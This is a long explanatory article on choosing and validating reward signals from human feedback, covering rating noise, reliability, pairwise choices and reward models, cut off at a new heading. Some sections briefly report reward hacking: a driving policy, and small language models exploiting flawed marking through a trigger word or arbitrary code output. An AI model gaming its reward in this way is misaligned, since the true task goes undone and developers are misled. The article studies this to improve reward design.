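# Choosing and Validating a Reward Signal from Human Feedback

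## What is a proxy reward, and what makes a signal fit to be one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. In a board game, the reward can be the final score. The designers of a chatbot, a tutoring program or a health app usually care about something slower and vaguer, such as whether a user is better off in a month, which they can't measure after each message. The outcome they care about is the *target outcome*. A *signal* is anything they measure from people that could become a reward, and the *proxy reward* is the signal they train the system to maximise in place of the target outcome.

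*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes Oralytics, an app that sends people messages encouraging them to brush their teeth. The team first wanted to reward brushing quality, which they could compute from sensors in an electric toothbrush. But the quality data only came through if the brush's dock was plugged in and the user stood within a few feet of it. They used brushing time in seconds instead, capped at 180 so that the system would gain nothing from over-brushing. Brushing time is a sensible proxy because dentists recommend 120 seconds and duration is part of the quality score, but three minutes of careless brushing still earns the maximum reward.

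*Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a "base policy", meaning the way things run before anyone optimises. In its traffic example, average speed passes this test because higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. The test covers only behaviour under the base policy. The same paper describes a trained driving policy that did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers, a case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the target.

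### How a reward changes behaviour

A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, heating a cold room earns more reward than heating a warm one, so the policy gradually shifts towards heating the room when it is cold, without anyone programming that rule.

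Heat the thermostat adds now changes the room's temperature a minute later. Full reinforcement learning accounts for such delayed effects by maximising a sum of rewards over many steps, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. In a *bandit* problem (named after slot machines), each round has one action and one reward, and the action doesn't affect later rounds. In a *contextual* bandit problem, the choice of action also depends on circumstances such as the time of day.

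Designers of health programmes often choose a bandit even though they know it is a simplification. Trella and colleagues accept that yesterday's message probably affects how receptive someone is today. But each Oralytics user provides only 140 occasions to learn from, and the data are noisy, so estimates of those delayed effects could be mostly error. Setting the discount factor γ to zero removes the need to estimate them, but the bandit then ignores anything that happens after its reward arrives, so a long-run benefit counts only if the reward itself reflects it.

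Kumar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health*, ran a bandit of this sort with 1,100 people, who received supportive text messages over eight weeks and rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5. For each version of a message, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible average rewards. It draws one value at random from each range and sends the version with the highest draw, so it still tries versions with few ratings but gradually stops sending those that keep scoring badly. The team assigned about half the messages this way and the rest purely at random. Under random assignment, messages with a web link had an average rating of 0.719 (rescaled to 0–1), and those without averaged 0.640. In line with this difference, 57% of the bandit's rated messages had a link, compared with 50% under random assignment.

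### The reward model

A language model in training produces far more text than people could ever score, so its designers train a second model to do the scoring. Lambert describes the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use those choices (on 33,000 prompts in the original paper) to train a *reward model* to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. The reward model is typically a language model adapted to output a single score. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for changing the language model too much from its starting point. One prompt and one answer make a complete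 episode, so this is closer to a bandit problem than to the thermostat. By 2026 the leading developers run many such rounds, and current recipes also use rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the split lets engineers test the reward model on its own and train the policy on material nobody has labelled. The split also adds a second gap, because the reward model's predictions stand in for people's choices, which already stand in for what the designers want.

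### Four families of signal, and a running example

Signals from people fall into four broad kinds. *Ratings* put a number on one item. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), participants report how appropriate, relatable or useful they found a message, and that score is the bandit's reward. *Preferences* are choices between items, as when ChatGPT showed Lambert two answers side by side and he chose between them. *Emotional responses* are what people feel or show. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2021 framework by Cui and colleagues that learns to translate the facial reactions of someone watching a machine into rewards. The researchers first give the watchers incentives, so that it is known what the watchers hope to see. *Behavioural outcomes* are things people do. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes an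 app for people cutting down on salt. Its algorithm receives a reward when the user engages with the app within 30 minutes, on the theory that engagement goes with low-sodium choices.

We can compare these families using a hypothetical programme that sends each participant one of 20 self-help messages every day. Each message suggests a short exercise. The target outcome is the participant's wellbeing after six weeks, and there are four candidate rewards, one from each family.

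| Candidate reward | Family | When it arrives | What could raise it without raising wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the message, 1 to 5 | Rating | Within minutes | A message that is pleasant to read |
| Choice between two messages | Preference | Within minutes | A more attractive title |
| Mood an hour later | Emotional response | One hour | A joke |
| Whether the person did the exercise | Behavioural outcome | Same day | An exercise so short that nobody skips it |

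Wellbeing itself is hard to use as the reward because each person receives 42 messages over six weeks but gives only one wellbeing score, at the end. If the score is good, we can't tell from it which of the messages helped.

### Five properties of a signal

*Reliability* is the share of a measurement's variance that would recur if the same thing were measured again. Suppose the programme's ratings have a variance of 1.44, and 0.72 of it would recur if everyone rated the same messages again next week. Reliability is then 0.72 / 1.44 = 0.5. The other half of the variance comes from passing moods, haste, and mistyped ratings.

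A signal can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. *Validity* is the degree to which a signal reflects the target outcome and not something else, and it can change while a programme is running. The designers of the salt app anticipate that, later in the study, a notification may still work as a reminder even though app engagement no longer tracks what people eat. The algorithm would then receive no reward and might send fewer messages than it should.

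*Sensitivity* is how far real treatment effects on a signal stand out from its random noise. A *treatment effect* is the average change that one *arm* causes relative to another, and an arm is a condition to which an experimenter randomly assigns people. Trella and colleagues warn that digital prompts tend to have small effects on near-term rewards, while stress, mood and the people someone is with affect behaviour throughout the day. In Kumar and colleagues' trial of randomly assigned messages, adding a link raised the average rating by 0.079, about two and a half times the standard error of that difference. Adding a rationale for the exercise raised it by 0.007, about a fifth of a standard error. (Both ratios are overstated because they treat every rating as independent, although the same people rated repeatedly.) We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the rationale does nothing or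 has an effect that a helpfulness rating is not sensitive enough to detect.

*Coverage* also matters, meaning how many people give the signal and which ones. Kumar and colleagues received 813 ratings for 8,521 assignments (9.5%), from about a fifth of the users. Response rates hardly differed between messages with and without a link, which is reassuring for that comparison, but we still don't know what the other four-fifths of users thought. Passive measurement can also miss people. Oralytics would have lost brushing-quality data from people who share a bathroom and cannot leave a dock plugged in there, and they may well differ from people who live alone.

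*Delay*, the time between the action and the signal, limits how often a policy can improve. Medical researchers have long dealt with delay by using a *surrogate*, a short-term measure from which they estimate a long-term treatment effect. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) gives the example of changes in cholesterol as a surrogate for later heart disease. A quicker signal tends to be less valid, though, because more can happen between it and the target outcome.

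### Why noise slows learning and bias misdirects it

Low reliability and low validity cause different problems. Suppose message A helps people more than message B, and that ratings reflecting only this benefit would average 3.6 for A and 3.4 for B. Individual ratings vary around those averages with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.2. The average of *n* independent ratings typically differs from the true average by about the standard error, SD/√*n*. The standard error is 0.24 with 25 ratings and 0.12 with 100, so halving it takes four times as many ratings.

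If B is funny, people enjoy it and rate it 0.3 points higher for reasons unrelated to wellbeing, so its ratings centre on 3.7. Collecting more ratings would only give a more precise estimate of 3.7.

| Ratings per message | Standard error of each average | Chance that A comes out ahead, noise only | Chance that A comes out ahead, with the 0.3 bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 | 72% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 88% | 28% |
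| 400 | 0.06 | 99% | 12% |
| 2,500 | 0.024 | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

With noise alone, patience is rewarded. With the bias, a small sample at least leaves some chance of picking A by luck, and more data takes that chance away. (A bias that lifted all 20 messages equally would be harmless here, because the policy depends only on which message scores higher.)

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) documents this problem in a survey of Facebook users that drew about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. In April its estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was never off by more than 4 points.

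They break such errors down with an exact formula. If n of N people respond, the error of the average equals the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer, times √((N − n)/n), times the standard deviation of the answers. With the response rate from the mental-health trial and the SD of 1.2 from above, a correlation of just 0.05 between liking a message and rating it moves the average by 0.18 points. If that correlation held for message B but not for A, it would wipe out nearly all of A's lead.

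*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a system trains on flawed rewards rather than merely averaging them. Small language models learned decimal arithmetic while a program marked each answer and the researchers controlled its errors. Moderate random errors delayed learning but left final performance about the same. Systematic errors in the model's favour did more harm. When the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off below what accurate marking achieved. When the word was "python", the model began writing Python-like code that output an arbitrary number, and its true score fell to almost zero. Errors that were rare at the start could still do this damage, because training made them common.

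One systematic error had only a mild effect. When the marking program wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and caught up. The messaging policy can't rephrase its 20 fixed messages, so if people unfairly mark down the best one, the policy stops sending it. Human raters' errors are also less predictable than those of a deliberately altered marking program, so the arithmetic results are a better guide to how rating errors affect a policy than to how large the effect will be.

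*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatically computed rewards, finds the same broad pattern but adds that random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, as it is in a six-week programme. With 1,000 participants, the programme sends 42,000 messages. If people rate them as rarely as they did in Kumar and colleagues' trial, it receives about 4,000 ratings, or 200 for each distinct message if all are sent equally often. That gives a standard error of 0.085. A behavioural signal with the same scatter, recorded by the app every time, would reduce the standard error to 0.026, but it would still favour the wrong message if its bias were larger than the real difference.

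## How noisy are ratings?

People who benefit equally from a message don't always give it the same rating, and one person may rate the same message differently a week later. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with the scoring of grant proposals and papers, sets out a common model of this. The score a rater gives an item is

y = aθ + b + ε

where θ is the item's true quality, b is the rater's own baseline, a is how far the rater stretches the scale, and ε is random error. Suppose two messages have true qualities of 3 and 4. A rater with a stretch of 1 and a baseline of 0 gives them 3 and 4 on average. A more generous rater, with a stretch of 0.5 and a baseline of 2.5, gives them 4 and 4.5. Both put the messages in the same order, but the generous rater scores the worse message as highly as the other rater scores the better one.

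When a learner pools everyone's ratings, random error averages out as ratings accumulate. Differences in raters' baselines also average out if the system assigns messages at random, because each message then gets a similar mix of generous and harsh raters. Without random assignment, these differences cause bias. If the app sends message A mostly to new users, and new users rate generously, A will look better than it is.

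Stretch gives some people more influence than others, which matters when tastes differ. Suppose 60% of participants prefer message A and 40% prefer B, all by half a point of true quality. A's supporters have a stretch of 0.5, so they rate A 0.25 points above B. B's supporters have a stretch of 2, so they rate B 1 point above A. In the pooled average, A gains 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 points and B gains 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so B scores higher although most people prefer A.

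### Agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others

*Test–retest reliability* compares one person's ratings of the same thing on two occasions. In studies of film recommendation, people who rated the same films more than once gave ratings that differed by a root mean square of 0.56 to 0.82 stars. If both ratings contain equally large, independent errors, dividing by √2 gives the typical error in one rating, 0.4 to 0.6 stars. Even a perfect prediction of someone's taste would miss their next rating by about that much.

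*Inter-rater reliability* compares different people's ratings of the same thing, and it can be far lower. In the messaging programme, the ratings had a variance of 1.44, of which half would recur the following week. It might break down like this (leaving out stretch for simplicity):

| Source of variation | Variance | Recurs when the same person rates again | Shared by different people |
|---|---|---|---|
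| Differences between messages that everyone notices | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| Raters' baselines | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| Individual taste in messages | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Passing moods, haste, mistyped ratings | 0.72 | No | No |

Test–retest reliability is 0.5, but the reliability of one person's rating as a guide to how others would rate the same message is 0.07 / 1.44, or about 0.05. A policy that looks for the best message for everyone can use only the 0.07 of variance that people share. If it learns each person's preferences, it can also use the 0.25 of variance that reflects them, but it then has far fewer ratings to learn from.

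### What averaging buys

Averaging over several raters leaves the shared variance alone and divides the rest by the number of raters. The *Spearman–Brown formula* follows from this. If one rating has reliability ρ, the mean of k ratings from different people has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4 and five raters, that is 2 / 2.6 = 0.77.

| Reliability of one rating | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 | Mean of 25 |
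|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

*PainterBench* (2026) uses the formula to plan how many ratings to buy. It starts from an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings that people had rated for creativity, in which one rating had a reliability of 0.39 and the mean of eight had 0.84. Turning the formula round, a target of 0.75 requires 3(1 − ρ)/ρ ratings, rounded up, which is five when ρ is 0.39 and 57 when it is 0.05. The messaging programme expects about 200 ratings per message. If they come from different people, the average has a reliability of 0.91, so very poor agreement between individuals needn't rule a signal out. (A bias that everyone shares, such as a liking for funny messages, counts as agreement here.)

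Unreliable ratings also make it hard to judge a reward model. Even a perfect model's correlation with people's average ratings can't exceed the square root of the reliability of those averages. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates this ceiling for ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. Two people who rated the same photograph differed by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.14. The ceiling was 0.37 with one rating per photograph and 0.78 with ten. A reward model that correlates at 0.35 with single ratings like these may therefore be nearly perfect.

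The formula treats raters' errors as independent from one item to the next, but they are correlated when the same strict person rates fifty items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that accounting for each rater's habits raises the number of raters an evaluation needs. For one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

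### Agreement on language-model answers

Even experts can disagree when they rate answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language-model answers to mental-health prompts. They used eight five-point scales for qualities such as empathy and correctness, after spending 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. One psychiatrist's rating had a reliability of only 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the scale, and 0.27 when the researchers pooled all eight scales. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled reliability to 0.53, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers concerning ADHD.

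Much of the disagreement was systematic. On the scale for how clearly an answer stated the chatbot's limits, one psychiatrist's ratings averaged 3.8 and another's 2.1. The stricter one gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches no psychiatrist's judgement, and that adding raters won't resolve the disagreement.

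That seems right where people hold different standards, but not all of the disagreement would hurt a learner. When every rater scores every answer, a constant gap between two raters doesn't change the order of the answers. The reliability figures include such gaps as error, so they understate how far the psychiatrists agreed about which answers were better. A long run of 2s is worse because it contains almost no information about which answers to prefer. Three people are also too few to show how common each standard is among psychiatrists.

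Other recent measurements are higher. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated a model's interpretations of things other people had said, and single ratings had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55. This study used a version of the statistic that ignores differences between raters' baselines, which may explain part of why its reliabilities are higher than the psychiatrists'. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model answers, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.97.

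Reliability depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on how careful the raters are. Suppose rating error has a variance of 0.5. If true quality varies a lot between answers, with a variance of 2, a single rating has a reliability of 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. If all the answers are decent and the variance in quality is only 0.2, reliability falls to 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29, even though the raters are just as careful. Reliability is likely to fall in this way as a system is trained, because it stops producing the obviously bad answers that everyone marks down.

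*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied this harder case by collecting 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time. People often disagreed widely about the same answer. Reward models' scores correlated less well with the average human rating among answers of similar quality, and among the answers people disagreed about most. Even a perfect model would show some of this drop because of the ceiling described above, since differences between similar answers are small compared with the noise. But a reward model still has to separate such answers when it guides training.

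Disputed answers also need more ratings. *DARC* (Zou, Chen et al., 2026) points out that the uncertainty in an answer's average grows in proportion to the spread of its ratings, so an answer with twice the spread needs four times as many ratings for the same certainty. A learner that picks the highest average from a handful of ratings will too often pick a disputed answer whose ratings happened to be high. *DARC* counters this by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. The penalty also counts against an answer that a majority finds excellent but a minority dislikes for good reasons, which the designers may or may not want.

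### Correcting for the rater

If the problem is that some raters are strict and others generous, we could estimate each person's baseline and subtract it. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) does this for ratings of sound quality. From each person's ratings, it subtracts the average gap between those ratings and everyone's average for the same recordings. To correct also for raters who use a wider or narrower range of the scale, it fits a straight line for each rater.

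This correction works best when each person rates many items. In Kumar and colleagues' text-message trial, the people who responded gave fewer than four ratings each on average. The variances in the table above imply that baselines have a standard deviation of 0.63, and that an estimate of one person's baseline from four ratings has a standard error of 0.51. The correction would therefore replace one error with another nearly as large. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes the programme chair of a large machine-learning conference, whose team tried adjusting for reviewers' habits in 2012 and "generally found it significantly harmful". Correcting for the wrong differences between raters also causes problems. In the simulations in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, methods that assumed raters differed only in baseline performed much worse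 as differences in stretch increased.

Many product experiments show each user only one version, so there are no other ratings from that user to correct with. Wang and Shah prove that the scores still contain some information, even if each rater distorts the scale arbitrarily, as long as each rater gives better items higher scores. For example, a generous rater might give the better of two items 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict rater would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each rater is randomly assigned a different item. If the generous rater gets the better item, it scores 0.9 and the worse one scores 0.1. Otherwise, the better item scores 0.3 and the worse one scores 0.7. Always choosing the higher score is therefore right half the time. But the gap is wider when the higher score is correct, so Wang and Shah choose the higher-scoring item with a probability that rises with the gap. With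 one of the functions they suggest, this is right 54% of the time. The gain is small, and a system that can get several ratings from each person has better options.

### Ratings that drift upwards

Baselines can also change over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. In one marketplace, the paper used detailed transaction data to separate out gains in satisfaction, and attributed much of the rise to buyers giving higher ratings without being any more satisfied.

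Inflation is especially likely to mislead a learning system, because the system tries different actions at different times. Suppose ratings in the messaging programme drift up by 0.1 points a week. A message that the policy sends mainly in weeks five and six will score 0.4 points higher than an equally good one sent mainly in weeks one and two. That is twice the real difference between messages A and B in the earlier example. Comparing only messages sent in the same week removes this advantage, but it doesn't help once most ratings reach 5, because better messages can't score any higher. Private ratings of an app's messages may inflate less than marketplace ratings, which can affect a seller's income and so may make buyers reluctant to give low ones.

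### Thumbs up, thumbs down and silence

Many chatbots and apps let users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button whenever they like. These ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but few users give them, and people with strong reactions are more likely to do so.

Suppose the programme sends each of two messages to 1,000 people. Message A helps 700 of them and message B helps 400, but B is funny. Of the people a message helps, 2% press thumbs-up for A and 10% for B. Of the people a message doesn't help, 2% press thumbs-down for either message.

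| | People helped | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | No response | Thumbs up as a share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 700 | 14 | 6 | 980 | 70% |
| Message B | 400 | 40 | 12 | 948 | 77% |

B looks better although it helped far fewer people. Most people gave no rating, and we don't know how to count them. Someone may have found the message useful and got on with the exercise, or disliked it and closed the app, or never read it. B scores higher whether we count silence as neutral (a net score of 28 per 1,000, against 8 for A) or as a thumbs-down (40 positive responses per 1,000, against 14 for A).

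A better check is to ask a small random sample of recipients for a rating and follow up with those who don't reply. The follow-up matters because asking alone can leave the response rate low, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' trial. Two hundred ratings with a high response rate would reveal a gap as large as the one between 70% and 40%. They could also show for which kinds of message the button ratings are too high.

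### Learning directly from ratings

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings with pairwise choices as training data in an early experiment. Twenty people taught simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. In one session they labelled individual clips of one or two seconds as good or bad, and in the other they chose the better of two clips. They had 30 minutes for their judgements in each session, and the order of the sessions was random.

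The method deals with baselines by giving each person a separate cut-off between "bad" and "good". The reward model scores every clip, and the method sets the cut-off so that the share of clips counted as good matches the share that the person labelled good. A strict rater therefore gets a high cut-off. Each participant also trained a separate robot, so the experiment avoided the problems of pooling raters.

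Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 choices. In a questionnaire, they described choosing as more demanding and more discouraging than rating, although they liked the two methods equally. In the running and swimming tasks, robots trained on ratings did as well as robots trained on choices, or better. But only seven people did each of these tasks, and one person's ratings produced a running robot that failed badly.

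In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips on scales with two to eight levels, and training worked better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. This is thin evidence for any particular scale because it comes from one expert and three training runs per setting. White and colleagues didn't measure whether people would give a clip the same rating twice, and they list fatigue and inconsistency over time as open problems.

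## Are choices between two options more consistent than ratings?

Instead of rating each self-help message, participants could look at two messages and pick the one they prefer. A choice doesn't come with a number, so a learning system needs a rule for turning choices into scores. Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every option a score r and assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

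If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance that a person chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Training estimates the scores from the choices. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, the best estimate of the difference is ln(73/27), or about 1.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions, and a single score means little on its own. The model can also predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time.

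### Why a choice cancels the rater's baseline

In the rating model y = aθ + b + ε, a generous rater's baseline b raises both messages' ratings equally, so it drops out when that person compares them. The stretch a changes the size of the difference but not which message is rated higher, so each participant's choice counts as one equal vote. In the earlier example, 60% of participants preferred A and 40% preferred B by the same amount. B scored higher because its supporters used more of the scale, but A would win a vote.

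Subtracting one person's two ratings also removes the baseline, and it keeps the size of the difference, whereas a choice keeps only the direction. When two options are close in quality and the noise is normally distributed, the direction carries 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the difference. With the variances assumed earlier for the programme's ratings, three ways of comparing two messages work out like this:

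| Method | Noise variance of the difference | Effective variance after any loss from choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rate one message each | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| One person rates both messages | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| One person chooses, with the same noise as rating both | 1.94 | 3.05 |

A choice is therefore worth more than two ratings only if the judgement itself is less noisy, because cancelling the baseline is not enough. The judgement's variance would need to be 10% lower to match ratings from two people, and 36% lower to match two ratings from one person.

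### Is choosing less noisy than rating?

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers, such as the ages of people in photographs, or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into choices and compared the two groups' error rates.

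If people chose by scoring each option in their heads and subtracting, choosing and rating would be equally accurate. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives revised figures in which choosing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks. The error rates for choosing and rating were 6% and 17% for the areas of circles, 13% and 17% for ages, and 40% and 42% for counting spelling mistakes. Choosing was also faster in every task. The seventh task, judging advertising taglines, is probably the most like judging self-help messages. It had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed with each other, which was 44% of the time when choosing and 42% when rating.

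In the same work, Shah and colleagues show that as judgements accumulate, the error in the estimated scores shrinks at the same rate whether people compare items or rate them. The better format therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is and how widely the items vary, not on the number of items or judgements. The exact point at which one format becomes better than the other is unknown, so they advise trying both on a few items with known answers.

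The choice of pairs also affects the size of the errors. If the programme compared its messages in a chain (first with second, second with third, and so on), the errors from all 19 comparisons would accumulate in the estimated gap between the first and last messages. Spreading comparisons over all the pairs, or comparing every message with one fixed reference message, avoids this.

More recent experiments have mostly found choices more consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same Chinese paintings in both formats. Five experts judged each category of 50 paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Their agreement averaged 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The experts made about twelve choices for every rating, but choices still produced more agreement when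 the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Some of the gap may come from the rating scale, because it had only five possible scores for 50 paintings.

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that comparisons need fewer judgements than ratings when the scale has few levels and the aim is a fine-grained ranking. Wang and Shah's result that ratings can beat comparisons assumes a continuous scale.

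Language models that act as judges show a similar pattern. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two models agreed on which of two answers was better 75% of the time when they scored the answers separately, and 88% of the time when they scored each answer relative to a human-written one. The relative scores also matched the majority of human judges more often (73%, against 63–69%).

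However, choices alone don't define a scale. Zhao and colleagues could use them to rank the landscapes and the figure paintings separately, but not to tell whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. They fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and used the choices to order the other paintings.

### What a choice throws away

Suppose 60 people prefer message A by 1 unit of benefit and 40 prefer message B by 5 units. If everyone votes for the message they prefer, A wins 60 to 40, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes puts A ahead by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. But choosing B gives its supporters 200 units of benefit in total, while choosing A gives its supporters only 60.

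Noise in people's choices can help here. If each person chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with benefit as the score, A's supporters would pick A only 73% of the time because they don't care much, while B's supporters would pick B more than 99% of the time. A would get about 44 votes and B about 56. The noise stops helping once preferences are strong enough to make choices almost certain, because a preference of 5 units then produces nearly the same choices as one of 50.

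Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce the average benefit. They divide the average benefit of the best possible policy by that of the policy that training produces. For the standard methods, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. It can be far larger when training also limits how much the model may change, depending on which pairs people compare. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical system loses.

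The problem also arises with only one person's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two language models, one with a better answer to a medical question and the other with better style elsewhere. Two developers could agree about which answer is better in every case but disagree about which improvement matters more. Their choices would be identical no matter how many they made, so any training method would select the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

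A Bradley–Terry model estimates how much better one option is than another from how often people choose each. But almost everyone will prefer an answer once an obvious spelling mistake is removed, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so both improvements look equally large. Most datasets also compare each pair only once, so they don't show how often people would choose one option over the other.

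Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, which took 6–10% longer than plain choices. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so people could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

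In a larger training run, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (52% and 51%). Training on the amounts did better when the researchers gave more weight to cases that people would pay more to fix (57% against 53%), but worse on matters of style. One would hope for this pattern from a method that concentrates on important cases, although weighting the test this way partly assumes that the stated amounts are the right measure of importance.

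Nobody had to pay, so the amounts were hypothetical. People also differ in how freely they name large sums, which is the stretch problem again. The proposed correction divides each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This stops people who name large sums from dominating, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care. In the example with 60 and 40 people, the designers would need other evidence that B's supporters gain five times as much.

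### When ratings and choices conflict

An early measurement of how often the two formats conflict came from Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. People rated a language model's answers from 1 to 7. Separately, people compared pairs of the same answers and could call them equal. The results for 500 pairs were:

| Ratings and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 41% |
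| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

The conflict rate is about 59%, and most of the conflicts involve ties. Where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third of pairs. Ordinary disagreement between people would cause some of these conflicts too. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was only 63%, even with half credit when only one of the two was a tie.

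They also trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people chose between the selected answers and a reference answer, the choice-trained model's answers won 45% of the time and the rating-trained model's won 39%. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained model's answers did slightly better. A test can therefore favour the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback that the test uses.

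*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) made a more closely matched comparison. The same people rated two answers on five-point scales, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0. The best model trained on choices scored 92.7 if it used the strength of preference and 91.5 if it didn't. Training on ratings first and then on choices raised the score to 93.7, and a further adjustment raised it to 94.1.

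The gaps are small and come from a single test, but they suggest that strength of preference matters more than the format people use to express it. Combining the formats also made sense because people still preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The work on Chinese paintings later combined choices and ratings for a similar reason.

Unlike in the 2023 experiment, preferences closely followed the gap between the two helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. One likely reason is that people chose just after rating both answers. Wang and colleagues also averaged several people's judgements.

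Choices weren't always consistent in their data, either. Agreement on the direction and strength of preference was a moderate 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.88 after the team kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair, dropped pairs on which even those differed widely, and removed pairs with no overall preference. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filtering removes disagreement.

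### How comparison changes what people notice

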